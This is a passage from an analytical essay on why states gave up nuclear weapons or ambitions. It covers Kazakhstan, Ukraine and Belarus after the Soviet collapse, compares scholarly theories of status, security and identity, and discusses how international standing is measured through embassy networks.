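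In April 1992 the foreign ministry turned this into a policy. It argued in an internal memorandum that Kazakhstan was a rightful but "temporary" nuclear state, and that this status would let it keep "powerful leverages over global processes, alongside leading powers". The following month Kassenov's centre made a similar legal argument in a report to the vice president. South African diplomats had argued in private that their country would be more respected without the bomb. The Kazakh memorandum is also internal evidence from before the decision, but it shows that officials expected influence from having the weapons, at least for a while.

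Baker told Nazarbayev that the NPT had no such category. Nazarbayev then asked President George H. W. Bush for a promise of immediate American help if anyone attacked or threatened Kazakhstan. "I was initially after security guarantees," he later recalled, as quoted by Eurasianet. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) likewise describes security as the new country's primary concern. The United States offered only the assurances it gave every non-nuclear member of the treaty.

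On 15 May 1992 Kazakhstan signed a collective security treaty with Russia and other former Soviet republics, and the next day President Nazarbayev wrote to President Bush that it would join the NPT as a non-nuclear state. He still tried to keep Russian-controlled weapons in Kazakhstan, but Washington refused. The two presidents announced the commitment on 19 May in a *Joint Declaration With President Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan* (1992). Nazarbayev told Bush he wanted "a grand and powerful US presence", and on the same trip he was to sign a deal with Chevron, which was considering investing $50 billion over 40 years in the Tengiz oil field.

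Kazakhstan's parliament didn't vote to join the NPT until December 1993, partly because the government wanted to be sure of getting any concessions that Ukraine won. Kazakhstan's conduct looks more like a search for protection, investment and American attention than an attempt to win admiration for restraint. Budjeryn thinks Nazarbayev may also have been keeping his options open. His concern for respectability mainly limited how far he could push, since he wanted good relations with the governments that were telling him his claim was illegitimate.

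### The test site and the national brand

The Soviet Union carried out 456 nuclear tests at Semipalatinsk between 1949 and 1989, 116 of them above ground. People who were children at the time have told Kassenova that nobody warned them not to look at the mushroom clouds. In February 1989 radioactivity from an underground test spread far beyond the site, and the poet Olzhas Suleimenov founded a protest movement, Nevada-Semipalatinsk, which drew huge numbers of people. Nazarbayev closed the site on 29 August 1991, exactly 42 years after the first test.

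The protests began before Kazakhstan had a foreign policy of its own, so they can't have started as an attempt to improve its image abroad. But Budjeryn points out that Suleimenov's movement was closely aligned with Nazarbayev and that Moscow agreed to the closure. When nationalists accused Nazarbayev in 1992 of capitulating to Washington, his government released declassified test results to emphasize the danger of nuclear weapons. Budjeryn judges that the tests were "a genuine factor" that Nazarbayev sometimes used strategically.

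Most of Kazakhstan's nation branding, the promotion of a favourable image of the country, came later. In 2006 it hosted the signing of a treaty that made Central Asia a nuclear-weapon-free zone. In 2009 the UN General Assembly adopted Kazakhstan's proposal to make 29 August the International Day against Nuclear Tests. Nazarbayev launched the ATOM Project, an international campaign and petition against testing, in 2012. Kazakhstan hosted talks between Iran and the major powers in 2013 and later became the site of an IAEA bank of low-enriched uranium, which countries can draw on for reactor fuel instead of building enrichment plants. Kassenova (2014), in *Kazakhstan and the Global Nuclear Order*, saw the talks and the fuel bank as signs that the country was seeking a greater role in global nuclear politics.

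The campaign continues in 2026, the 35th anniversary of the test site's closure, the 30th of the opening of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty for signature and the 20th of the Central Asian treaty. In *Kazakhstan 2026*, which a Kazakh government website has published, the Slovenian think tank IFIMES writes that the country has turned its history into "foreign-policy capital". The analysis lists many activities but no case in which another government changed its policy out of respect for Kazakhstan. Some of the activities also depend on other assets. Kazakhstan would be a natural partner for the IAEA in any case because it is the world's largest uranium producer.

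Branding can also help an authoritarian government at home, because foreign recognition makes its leader look like a statesman. Nazarbayev ruled for nearly three decades, and Kassenova describes "deliberate mythmaking" that presented disarmament as his personal achievement. Officials worried that Suleimenov might become a political rival. Tulegen Zhukeev, the most senior nuclear negotiator after the president, disappeared from official accounts after he joined the opposition. Kassenova also contrasts the money spent on "image projects" with conditions near the test site, where some villages have no running water and survivors must travel to distant cities for treatment. This neglect gives reason to doubt that compassion for the victims has been the government's main motive.

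The Kazakh public's anger about nuclear testing seems sincere. Kassenova says that every family she has met in the region where the tests took place has lost someone too young. The anger also turned many people against nuclear power, which the government had wanted since the 1990s but won approval for only in a 2024 referendum. If the government had manufactured this anger for its own purposes, it probably would not have let it interfere with its energy policy.

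Most of the campaign came more than a decade after the 1992 decision, so it can't explain that decision. It does give Kazakhstan's leaders a reason not to reverse it, because a government that has made renunciation part of the national story, as the ANC did in South Africa, would find it harder to justify seeking a bomb.

### Ukraine wants credit as an owner

Ukraine had a larger arsenal than Kazakhstan, a factory that built intercontinental missiles and more reason to fear Russia. It argued about the weapons for much longer, while Belarus hardly argued about them.

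| | Kazakhstan | Ukraine | Belarus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads for long-range missiles and bombers | About 1,400 | About 1,800 | 81 |
| Position before independence | None | Would become non-nuclear | Would become non-nuclear |
| Main demands | Security guarantees; temporary nuclear status | Security guarantees; compensation; recognition as owner | None before joining the NPT |
| Parliament votes to join the NPT | December 1993 | November 1994 | February 1993 |
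| Last warheads leave | 1995 | May 1996 | November 1996 |

Sagan argued that the NPT had changed what earned a state respect, and he contrasted Ukraine with France. He found Ukraine's renunciation hard to explain with the security model. Nuclear weapons had put France in the company of the United States and Britain, whereas keeping them would have grouped Ukraine with Iraq, Iran and North Korea.

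Budjeryn's archival evidence offers some support for this. In a February 1993 memorandum on nuclear options, Ukraine's foreign ministry strongly recommended renunciation to the country's leaders, warning that Ukraine would otherwise become a "violator of the international nonproliferation regime" and set a dangerous precedent. That July the ministry criticised supporters of slow disarmament for ignoring the risk of isolation and sanctions. When an American official, Thomas Graham, went to Kyiv in September 1994 to urge Ukraine to join what he called the "club of civilization", he found that its leaders had already made up their minds. Budjeryn concludes that the three countries disarmed partly "because of the kind of states they wanted to be".

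The archives also show that Sagan's account leaves out a good deal. Ukraine first declared its intention to become non-nuclear in July 1990, before it was independent. The 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident had turned many Ukrainians against anything nuclear, and against Moscow. Volodymyr Vasylenko, who helped to draft the declaration, also gave a strategic reason, which was that Ukraine could not be fully independent with weapons that tied it to Russia's command system. Status was also a motive. Ukraine and Belarus tried to join the NPT in 1990, but Moscow blocked them, and one of Ukraine's ambassadors later said that part of the purpose was to remind the world that Ukraine existed.

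Ukraine's fear of becoming a pariah did not have to overcome a strong desire for the bomb, because hardly anyone in Kyiv wanted a permanent deterrent. General Volodymyr Tolubko, a member of parliament who had commanded a missile division, was one of the few who argued for one openly, and even his plan depended on Russian cooperation. The foreign ministry replied that Moscow would agree only in return for a close political and military union, which most Ukrainian leaders were trying to avoid.

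The main dispute between Ukraine and Russia was over who owned the weapons. By 1992 relations had worsened, and Ukrainian politicians objected to Russia's claim to be the only heir to the Soviet arsenal. In December the foreign ministry told Western embassies that Ukraine had as much right as Russia to become a nuclear-weapon state, that it was choosing not to, and that it owned the components of the warheads on its soil. As the owner, Ukraine could ask for compensation and expect credit for disarming, because a state can win admiration for giving up a weapon only if others accept that the weapon belonged to it. Russia rejected the ownership claim, and negotiations stalled in 1993.

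*The Power of the NPT* (Budjeryn 2016) describes several ways in which the treaty worked against Ukraine's claim to Soviet nuclear weapons. Nobody disputed that Ukraine had inherited Soviet tanks and aircraft, but the treaty put nuclear weapons under different rules. It recognized only nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states, with no category for an "owner" or a "temporary" nuclear power. It also put the burden of proof on the new states and made American and Russian pressure on them look legitimate. Budjeryn thinks that without the NPT Ukraine's disarmament might have taken longer and required more American effort. This is good evidence that the treaty mattered, but a government can obey a rule to avoid the consequences of breaking it, without caring much about being admired.

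### Assurances, fuel and money

Concern about standing also does little to explain the timing. In November 1993, nine months after the foreign ministry's warning, Ukraine's parliament approved START, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces, but rejected an article requiring Ukraine to join the NPT and asked for security guarantees and compensation first. The terms offered to Ukraine changed over the following year, while other countries' view of new nuclear states stayed much the same.

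In January 1994 Russia agreed to supply fuel for Ukraine's power reactors in return for the uranium in the warheads, with the United States covering the cost. Washington had already set aside $175 million to help Ukraine dismantle its missiles. Ukraine also had hyperinflation and needed loans from the International Monetary Fund, in which the United States had great influence. Ukraine's parliament voted to join the NPT in November 1994. On 5 December, in the Budapest Memorandum, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it, but they did not promise to defend it. The English text used the word "assurances" for these promises, while the Ukrainian and Russian texts used the word for "guarantees".

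The Arms Control Association's review of Budjeryn's book *Inheriting the Bomb* reports her conclusion that Ukraine could not risk international isolation. It depended on other countries for recognition, loans and protection, and Ukrainian officials had little reason to treat these needs separately. The fear of isolation helps explain why Ukraine never formally withdrew its promise to disarm. Money and security assurances better explain why parliament finally agreed to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1994.

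American policy also gave the new states a reason to value the weapons. High-level American delegations visited capitals they had previously ignored and asked first about the warheads, while the local governments were preoccupied with economic collapse. Some officials concluded that the weapons were a way to keep American attention. In May 1992 the United States accepted all three countries as parties to START alongside Russia, which raised their standing. They received this recognition both because they had promised to disarm and because the treaty could not cover their missiles without them.

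### Belarus, the easiest case

Belarus's foreign minister, Petr Kravchanka, made the most direct appeal to standing in any of the three countries. He told parliament before its vote in February 1993 that joining the NPT would be "a significant step to advance the international standing of our motherland". Belarus made no demands for money or guarantees beforehand, though the United States made an initial commitment of $59 million for disarmament and related work that July. But Kravchanka was asking for very little sacrifice. Chernobyl had contaminated about a fifth of Belarus's territory, its leaders were content to rely on Russia, and the speaker of parliament said that Belarus did not control the weapons.

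Belarus's non-nuclear commitment proved easy to loosen. Alexander Lukashenko, who became president in 1994, suspended the removal of the last 18 missiles in 1995 because he expected Belarus and Russia to unite, and the transfers resumed only after Russia intervened. A referendum in February 2022 removed the pledge to be a nuclear-free zone from the constitution. In 2023 Vladimir Putin announced that Russia would station shorter-range nuclear weapons in Belarus, and both governments said later that year that the first had arrived. The NPT permits this if Russia keeps control of them, so Belarus is formally still a non-nuclear-weapon state. *Assurances Are Not Guarantees*, an article in a Yale journal, calls Belarus "the model signatory" that defected. By 2023 Lukashenko had little reason to care what those who had admired Belarus in 1993 thought, because Western governments had already imposed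 heavy sanctions on him and his main ally was Russia, which owned the weapons.

### The lesson after the invasion

Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022, breaking the promises it had made in Budapest. A commentary in The Japan Times (2025) concludes that security comes from power rather than treaties, and that for many countries power means nuclear weapons. Ukrainian support for having nuclear weapons has grown. According to *Assurances Are Not Guarantees*, about 30 percent of Ukrainians wanted to keep the weapons in 1994, and 73 percent supported restoring them in December 2024. The two questions are not quite the same, since keeping existing weapons is easier than building new ones. In a November 2024 poll, developing nuclear weapons was slightly more popular than NATO membership as a way to guarantee Ukraine's security.

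These Ukrainians are judging a security bargain, and their answers don't show whether renunciation brought their country respect. But the two are connected, because if people think a weapon would have prevented an invasion, a government needs a much larger reward to justify giving it up, and praise is unlikely to be enough. The invasion also made the praise of the 1990s seem worth little, because one of the countries that had welcomed Ukraine into the NPT was now attacking it.

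Asked whether the people of Ukraine and Kazakhstan should regret the decision to give up the weapons, Kassenova answered "Absolutely not", arguing that nuclear programmes would have hindered both countries in rebuilding their economies and strengthening their sovereignty. Her argument concerns what the two governments could realistically have done in the 1990s, and archival evidence supports it. Ukraine would have needed years and a lot of money to turn the Soviet missiles into a deterrent that did not depend on Russia, and it had neither. This does not rule out that Ukraine would be safer today if it had somehow managed to do so.

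Regret in Ukraine does not mean that other countries will build the bomb. According to a 2023 publication of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, more than thirty states have started nuclear weapons programmes, but only ten have acquired the weapons. The publication attributes this gap to alliances with nuclear powers, American pressure, the difficulty of managing such a programme and strong norms against the weapons. The first two reasons depend on the United States, which the Swedes who called for a Nordic deterrent in January 2026 no longer considered reliable.

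Kazakhstan shares a land border of thousands of kilometres with Russia, so it has more reason than most countries to take the invasion of Ukraine as a warning. Its government still presents giving up its nuclear weapons as a success. Even IFIMES, in its admiring anniversary analysis, cautions that the Kazakh experience is not "a universal security formula".

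## What comparisons across countries find

Sweden, South Africa and Kazakhstan gave up different things under different pressures, so their histories can't show how often a wish for standing leads states to do without nuclear weapons. Several political scientists have compared countries to find common motives. Most think that standing or national identity matters, but they disagree about how. In most of the reversals they discuss, the country was also becoming safer.

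### Prosser's three paths

Prosser's *Much Ado about Nothing?* (2017) is the broadest of these comparisons. It counts 31 states that have at least had nuclear ambitions since 1945, and lists 22 that had given them up by 2007. Giving up nuclear weapons, or a serious effort or ambition to get them, is called nuclear reversal.

Prosser defines nuclear ambition broadly, counting any state whose leaders considered whether nuclear weapons would be possible or useful, or authorised defence research that could lead to them. South Africa is the only country on the list that had built nuclear weapons. Kazakhstan, Ukraine and Belarus are not on it because they never controlled the weapons on their soil. The list includes Iraq, whose ambitions ended with the American-led invasion of 2003, and Iran, which stopped in 1979 and started again in 1984. It also records Canadian reversals in 1945 and 1958, although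 Urban found no cabinet-level discussion of a Canadian bomb between those years.

Prosser's theory starts from an idea that the sociologist Johan Galtung applied to international politics in the 1960s. A state that ranks high in some respects and low in others is more frustrated than one that ranks low in everything, because its achievements lead it to expect better treatment. A bomb can then look like a quick way to raise its rank, particularly to a large country without a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, such as India, or to an isolated one, such as North Korea. But states can also gain rank through diplomacy, by defending international rules or by promoting social reform. Once most governments regard acquiring a bomb as a breach of the rules, a state that acquires one will find it harder to gain rank in these other ways.

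A state can come to prefer the peaceful kinds of standing in three ways.

| Path | What changes | How Prosser measures it | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomatic integration | An isolated state gains recognition and begins to value cooperation | Isolation, based on missing recognition by neighbours and major powers, falls below one-half | South Africa, Libya, South Korea |
| Middle-state ambitions | A state that wants to be known for diplomacy and good citizenship meets the new norm against acquiring the bomb | Scholars usually class the state as a middle power, and the date is in the 1960s or later | Sweden, Switzerland |
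| Loss of military prestige | The armed forces' ideas about rank carry less weight in government | Military spending falls substantially as a share of GDP | Brazil, Argentina, perhaps West Germany and Japan |

Each path also requires a falling threat. The state's five-year average number of militarised disputes with other countries has to drop to half the highest level since its nuclear ambitions began.

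Brazil's leaders seem to have changed how they sought standing. The generals who ruled from 1964 to 1985 wanted nuclear weapons largely as a symbol of world power. Their civilian successors preferred to seek standing through regional leadership and economic progress, and nuclear ambitions threatened their relations with countries that could help. Brazil's disputes with other states had ceased by the late 1980s. There is also an economic explanation. Solingen's *Nuclear Logics* compares nine states in East Asia and the Middle East and finds a clear difference in nuclear policy between leaders who favour integration into the world economy and leaders who reject it. Brazil's civilian leaders wanted both trade and respect, and giving up nuclear ambitions served both aims.

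Prosser uses Libya to question the idea that military threats make states disarm. The American vice president Dick Cheney called Libya's renunciation one of the by-products of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, but Muammar Gaddafi had offered in May 1999, before either war, to give up his weapons programmes. One of Gaddafi's sons said his father expected Libya to "become a negotiator and work with the big powers". Prosser accepts that economic sanctions may have helped, so the case is stronger evidence against force as a cause of disarmament than against material pressure in general.

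None of Prosser's measures directly captures a desire for status. Military spending can fall because the generals have lost prestige or because the country has less to fear. Recognition by neighbours tends to rise as disputes with them fall. Reversals that follow these changes would fit his theory, but they would also fit the simpler view that states give up nuclear ambitions when they feel safe.

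The middle-state path covers only Switzerland, Sweden and Australia. Five of the seven states that Prosser classes as middle states appear on his list of reversals, but Norway's reversal came in 1950 and Canada's second one in 1958, before the norm that he dates to the 1960s.

### Why the paths exclude major powers

Prosser does not apply his three paths to the United States, Russia, Britain, France or China, or to India, a near-major power that already has the bomb. Major powers are used to first-rank status, so they would see giving up their nuclear weapons as a demotion and expect other states to treat them less well afterwards. The theory therefore explains why major powers would refuse restraint as well as why a middle power might gain from it.

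His example is Britain, which kept its nuclear force after the Cold War even though it faced a much smaller threat. Decades earlier, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan had said the force put Britain where it ought to be, "in the position of a Great Power". His remark can't show why later governments kept the weapons, since they could have wanted insurance against the threat returning. But no major power has disarmed, so there is no counterexample to the claim.

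Prosser classes Brazil, Germany and Japan as near-major powers, and all three gave up their nuclear ambitions, so size alone does not rule out restraint. But none of them had a bomb yet, and it seems to be much harder for a state to give up a mark of rank it already has. Prosser thinks a major power would probably do so only if the strongest states changed their idea of what it means to lead the world, and he suggests they could start by giving nuclear weapons a smaller role in their military doctrines. His 22 reversals therefore provide very little evidence of what a leading power would do.

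### Iran since 2017

Prosser asked whether Iran might follow South Africa or Brazil. In 2015 Iran had agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. He did not count this as a reversal, but thought it might allow time for one. He thought further isolation and sanctions were unlikely to work because they would add to Iran's frustration over its rank. He recommended diplomatic recognition, membership of the World Trade Organization, a larger role in regional diplomacy and security talks with the United States.

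The United States instead left the nuclear agreement with Iran in May 2018, and Iran stepped up its nuclear work, as Farago (2025) recounts in *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*. Under the agreement, Iran would have needed about a year to enrich enough uranium for one weapon. By 2023, American officials put the figure at one to two weeks. Iran and Saudi Arabia restored diplomatic relations that year, a step Prosser had favoured, but Iran went on enriching uranium. By spring 2025, President Trump was offering Iran a choice between a new deal and an attack. In June, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

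Up to that point, Prosser was right that pressure would not make Iran reverse course. But a theory based only on security predicts the same thing, because the events that isolated Iran also threatened it. His more interesting claim, that recognition could change what Iran wanted, remains untested because Iran never had recognition from Washington and a lower threat at the same time.

### Persuaded, conforming or following

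In *Nonproliferation Norms*, Rublee (2009) distinguishes three ways in which other states' opinions could have led Japan, Egypt, Libya, Sweden and Germany to do without nuclear weapons. In persuasion, leaders stop wanting the weapon. In social conformity, they still want it but care more about gaining other states' approval or avoiding their disapproval. In identification, they follow the example of a state or group that is important to them.

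Restraint that rests on conformity is likely to last only as long as others' approval does. But persuasion, conformity and identification are hard to tell apart from outside while the norm is strong. Rublee warns that states may rethink their choices if the treaty and the social pressures around it weaken, which implies that persuasion alone does not explain their restraint. Sweden shows signs of both persuasion and conformity. Most Swedes still oppose a Swedish bomb, but the government's enthusiasm for disarmament faded as its partners changed.

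In *Ideas, Beliefs, and Nuclear Policies*, Long and Grillot (2000) study only two countries, South Africa and Ukraine, and ask which group each wanted to belong to. White South African leaders saw their country as part of the West. After the Second World War they tried to join NATO, but it turned them down. In 1955 they settled for a naval agreement with Britain, which Britain ended twenty years later. On this account, they built the bomb to blackmail the West into not abandoning them. When the Cold War ended, the bomb no longer worked as blackmail and became an obstacle to being accepted by the West, so they scrapped it.

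Ukraine's leaders described their country as a "100% European state". President Leonid Kravchuk said its membership of the community of European nations depended on giving up the weapons.

Long and Grillot's account helps explain why South Africa built bombs for which it had hardly any military targets. But the same belief about belonging to the West led first to building the bombs and then to dismantling them, so it takes the end of the Cold War to explain the change of policy. On Ukraine, Long and Grillot rely mostly on public statements by a government that needed Western help. Budjeryn's later archival work confirms that Ukrainian officials feared isolation, but also shows how hard they bargained over ownership, money and security. Long and Grillot caution against drawing general policy advice from two cases.

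### Fear and pride

In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation*, Hymans asks why any state builds nuclear weapons, given that many more can build them than have. He compares leaders in France, Australia, Argentina and India, and finds that those who wanted the bomb shared a particular idea of their nation.

Hymans's chapter *Leaders' national identity conceptions and nuclear choices* sets out the theory. A leader's idea of the nation includes what it naturally stands for and how high it naturally ranks, both measured against a rival country or group. The leader may see that rival as an enemy or as a competitor within a larger community, as in sport, and may see the nation as at least the rival's equal or as naturally below it.

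| | The nation is at least the rival's equal | The nation is naturally below the rival |
|---|---|---|
| The rival is an enemy | Fear and pride: likely to seek a bomb | Fear without pride: likely to seek a nuclear-armed protector |
| The rival is a competitor within a larger community | Pride without fear: may want nuclear technology, but is unlikely to seek a bomb | Neither: unlikely to seek a bomb |

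Fear makes leaders overestimate the threat, rush their decisions and confuse destructive power with political power. It also makes them want something that will calm them, whether or not it makes the country safer. Pride makes them believe that their country can build nuclear weapons, avoid accidents and manage without allies. Hymans thinks that a leader who feels both fear and pride is almost certain to decide to build the weapons once in power, if the country has some nuclear experience, competes closely with its rival and gives its leader enough control over the state.

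Pride without fear is the combination most directly relevant to whether restraint can bring status. Hymans suggests that leaders with this combination may see some status in having a bomb but forgo it to avoid provoking their rivals, and might even argue that abstaining would bring more status. They may also build up a nuclear industry and reject the NPT as discriminatory without wanting a weapon. Reversals are therefore harder to count, because some of the states on Prosser's list may have had less to reverse than their behaviour suggested.

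Hymans's main finding is that most leaders never wanted the bomb much. He argues that they therefore needed no reward for going without it, which challenges the view that states hold back in order to be admired. He also doubts that the NPT explains their restraint. Many more states could build a bomb than had one even before the treaty system became a serious influence in the mid-1970s. For years inspectors visited only the sites that governments declared, so a state that distrusted its neighbours could not have found the treaty very reassuring. And India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998 even though they had a position in international society to lose. He accepts that the treaty helped some countries along a path they had already chosen.

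### Does security come first?

Farago accepts that norms and domestic politics influence nuclear decisions, but argues that security concerns shape both. On this view, a state can attend to its standing only when it is safe enough. He begins with the cases that Sagan used against the security model. India's leaders argued about the bomb for years, but China had tested one in 1964, and India failed to get satisfactory guarantees from the superpowers before its own test in 1974. In Argentina, defeat by Britain helped bring down the military regime, and the change of government eased tensions abroad. Ukraine insisted on security assurances.

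Iran in the 1980s is his best case. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the 1979 revolution and became the country's most powerful man, considered nuclear weapons contrary to Islam, and his government froze reactor contracts and cut the staff of the atomic energy agency. Iraq invaded in 1980 and was using chemical weapons by 1984, while the major powers went on supporting it. Iran resumed its nuclear work that year, abandoning Khomeini's moral objection within about five years of the revolution. In 1988 Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, then speaker of parliament, told the Revolutionary Guard that once a war becomes serious "all the moral teachings of the world are not very effective".

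Farago's other new case, North Korea, is less convincing. In 1994 Kim Jong-il agreed to freeze and eventually dismantle the nuclear programme, against the advice of his generals, in return for security guarantees, two power reactors and better relations with the United States. Farago counts this as a security decision because economic collapse threatened the regime. But if security includes fuel, aid and diplomatic relations, almost any motive can count as security. North Korea had also just lost much of its Russian and Chinese support, which in the usual version of the security model should have made a bomb more attractive. By the late 1990s it had secretly resumed pursuing nuclear weapons. Farago also chose both countries because security had weighed heavily in their decisions, so the two cases can't show how often it does.

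Hymans offers a partial answer to Farago. In an article on Australia, he agrees that states seek their own nuclear weapons only when they feel an extraordinary threat, but argues that this feeling is more often mistaken than justified. He says that lasting mistakes usually come from a national identity built on fear and loathing of a rival. Some of Farago's own evidence supports this. In May 1979, more than a year before Iraq invaded, one of Khomeini's advisers told an energy expert that he had a duty to build the bomb because "our civilization is in danger", while Khomeini, who faced the same dangers, was closing the programme down.

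Prosser's British example also shows that a lower threat is not always enough for disarmament. But none of these studies describes a state that gave up nuclear weapons for the sake of its standing while a serious threat to it was growing. Prosser reports that all but two reversals coincided with a measurable improvement in security. A falling threat seems to be almost a precondition, and standing probably matters most once a government feels safe enough to choose.

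### What a few cases can't settle

Scholars who compare countries often explain the same decision differently. The table shows how four of them explain particular cases. It gives Solingen's view as Prosser reports it.

| Country | Prosser | Solingen | Farago | Long and Grillot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Less isolation and a lower threat | Leaders who depended on export-led growth | Need to keep the bomb out of untrustworthy hands | Wish to be accepted by the West |
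| Argentina | Loss of military prestige and a lower threat | Leaders who depended on export-led growth | Change of regime after a lost war, which eased tensions | – |
| South Korea | Less isolation and a lower threat | Leaders who depended on export-led growth | American threats to abandon it | – |
| Ukraine | Not counted as a reversal | – | Security assurances | Wish to belong to the West |

All these explanations could be partly right, and a handful of countries can't show how much each one matters. In South Africa, the end of the war in Angola, the end of the Cold War, a new president and the first steps away from apartheid all came between 1988 and 1991, so their effects are hard to separate. Four causes that can each be present or absent make 16 combinations, and a study of five countries can cover at most five of them.

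Motives are also hard to read from speeches. Prosser quotes de Klerk telling parliament in June 1990 that South Africa might soon be "playing a full and unrestricted role in the international community". But de Klerk could have been talking only about apartheid, and the foreign ministry's private memo of 1988 is much better evidence for Prosser's argument. Hymans's method carries a similar risk, because someone who already knows that a leader chose the bomb may find fear and pride in that leader's speeches more easily. The fairest test would use what leaders said about their country before they faced the decision.

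The choice of countries can also make restraint look easier to explain than it is. All five of Rublee's countries went without nuclear weapons, and Prosser's article assigns only nine of its 22 reversals to a path, two of them tentatively. Hymans's selection is better in this respect because France and India built nuclear weapons while Australia and Argentina did not. To test whether wanting to be a good international citizen leads to restraint, scholars would also have to study states that wanted this and kept their weapons anyway.

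Some of the successes may not last. Prosser dates South Korea's reversal to 1982 and Saudi Arabia's to 2004. In April 2023, with North Korea's arsenal growing, more than 56 percent of South Koreans polled wanted their country to have its own nuclear weapons. Saudi Arabia, worried about Iran, was resisting American pressure to promise not to enrich uranium.

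## What measures of standing, surveys and experiments show

A government that gives up a weapon in the hope of raising its standing has acted for status even if its standing never rises, because a motive depends on what leaders expect. But leaders learn from other countries' experience, and if giving up weapons never raised anyone's standing, they would have little reason to keep expecting it to.

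### Counting embassies

Researchers usually measure a state's status by counting the embassies that other governments keep in its capital. Embassies require money and staff, so where a government opens them is better evidence of its priorities than its diplomats' praise for other countries. Embassy records also go back to the nineteenth century, long before opinion polls.

Network measures give more weight to an embassy from a state that itself hosts many, whereas a plain count weights all embassies equally. If two countries each host 20 embassies, and one hosts the American, Chinese and German embassies while the other's come mostly from small neighbours, the first will rank higher. The political scientist Jonathan Renshon has used such a measure to study whether states start more conflicts when they rank lower than their power would suggest.

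In *Recognizing International Status* (2018), Marina Duque uses the embassy network to study what raises a state's status. She finds that status reinforces itself, and that states recognise others similar to themselves rather than those with the most impressive attributes. If she is right, building a bomb or signing a treaty is unlikely to change a state's status much on its own. Giving up weapons might help indirectly, by making a state look more like the countries it wants to join.

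Embassies are an imperfect sign of esteem. *Dependent Diplomacy* (2013) describes how governments use diplomatic ties to signal approval or disapproval of a regime, often following their partners, and rely on missions abroad to gain prestige. So an embassy may reflect the sender's ambitions more than its respect for the host. War can also close diplomatic posts. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reports in *Key Findings*, from its Global Diplomacy Index, that the war in Ukraine led to the closure of 11 foreign consulates there. Those closures are not evidence that other governments thought less of Ukraine.

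The count also has a ceiling. A country such as Sweden already has diplomatic relations with nearly every state, so it could become much more admired without gaining many embassies. The measure works best for states that start out isolated, but those states are usually changing in several ways at once.

Other measures have different gaps.

| Measure | What researchers count | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
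| Embassies received | Foreign embassies in the capital | Changes in esteem for a country that already hosts most of them |
| Network rank | Embassies, weighted by the rank of the sender | The importance a government attaches to low-ranked neighbours |
| Elected posts | Seats and chairs won in international bodies | Whether the state won on merit or because it was its region's turn |
| Co-sponsorship | Which states back one another's draft resolutions at the UN | Whether they respect the sponsor or simply agree with the text |
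| Expert rankings | Scores that scholars or diplomats give each country | What governments think, if the experts judge mainly by size and wealth |

Acevedo Ossa's doctoral dissertation, *The Architecture of Recognition*, combines co-sponsorship data with interviews of diplomats in New York. Its theory is that governments grant recognition to states that seem both competent and "warm", meaning well-intentioned and part of the same group. This could explain why building a weapon and giving one up can both appeal to states that want status. A bomb is a sign of competence but may make a state look threatening, while a state that could build one and doesn't may seem both competent and well-intentioned. A state that could never have built one would gain less from not having it.

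Some researchers combine several measures. *Remeasuring Status*, a master's thesis (Yu, 2025), uses material capabilities, membership of institutions, diplomatic recognition and prestige. A combined index may describe a country's overall position better than a count of embassies alone, but it is poorly suited to testing whether weapons or restraint bring status. If the index includes military power, a state can raise its score just by arming. A state that disarms could likewise raise its score by joining treaties and international bodies.

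### Does status follow the bomb, or giving it up?

Park and Goulart (2020), in *Nuclear Proliferation and the Quest for Prestige*, asked whether states gain status by acquiring sensitive nuclear technology, and whether states that already have it gain more by cooperating with the NPT system and being seen as responsible custodians. Their abstract describes what they expected to investigate but gives no results, and they do not seem to have published an answer to either question.

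The closest evidence on whether giving up weapons raises a state's status is Duque's finding that nuclear weapons and human rights conventions both rarely do. The PRIO note on her book adds that states' standing often does not match their resources, a pattern the book tests systematically. This evidence suggests that the bomb is a poor way to gain status, and it gives little reason to think restraint works better. But Duque studied recognition in general, and an average over many countries could hide a few in which giving up a weapon made a difference.

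A before-and-after comparison of South Africa would not settle whether disarming had such an effect, even though the country was isolated before it disarmed and well connected afterwards. The table shows why, using real dates but invented embassy numbers for a country that hosts 40 embassies at the start of 1990 and 100 a few years later.

| Period | New embassies | What other governments knew about disarmament | Political change |
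|---|---|---|---|
| February 1990 to July 1991 | 10 | Nothing | ANC legal again; Mandela free |
| July 1991 to March 1993 | 20 | South Africa had joined the NPT | Talks on a new constitution |
| March 1993 to April 1994 | 10 | It had built and destroyed six bombs | Preparations for a democratic election |
| After April 1994 | 20 | The same | Mandela president |

The first 10 embassies opened before foreign governments knew of any disarmament, so they can't have been a reward for it. The other 50 opened after South Africa joined the NPT, but apartheid was also ending then. On these figures, disarmament could account for anywhere from none to all of those 50.

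A comparison with another country could narrow that range. If a country that ended white minority rule without ever having a bomb had gained 55 embassies over a similar period, that would leave 5 of South Africa's 60 for disarmament to explain. If it had gained 40, that would leave 20. The result depends almost entirely on the choice of country, and hardly any countries are suitable. Zimbabwe ended white minority rule in 1980 and had no bomb, but no government had formally recognised its predecessor, Rhodesia, so it started with far fewer embassies than South Africa.

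Even accurate embassy counts might give the wrong weight to the governments South Africa cared about. A contribution to the academic forum *Recognition in Foreign Policy (Analysis) and (The Study of) Diplomacy* argues that South Africa has mainly sought recognition from its African neighbours, rather than recognition as a great power. A network measure would give those neighbours' embassies less weight than American or French ones. South Africa's return to the IAEA's General Conference in 1991 is a more specific sign of nuclear respectability than any embassy, though the delegates were also responding to the end of apartheid.

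India, by contrast, tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The UN Security Council condemned the tests, and the United States imposed sanctions. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate controls on nuclear exports, had formed in response to India's first test in 1974. In 2008 it made an exception that let India buy nuclear fuel and technology for civilian use without joining the NPT. This could encourage a government that wants both nuclear weapons and international acceptance.

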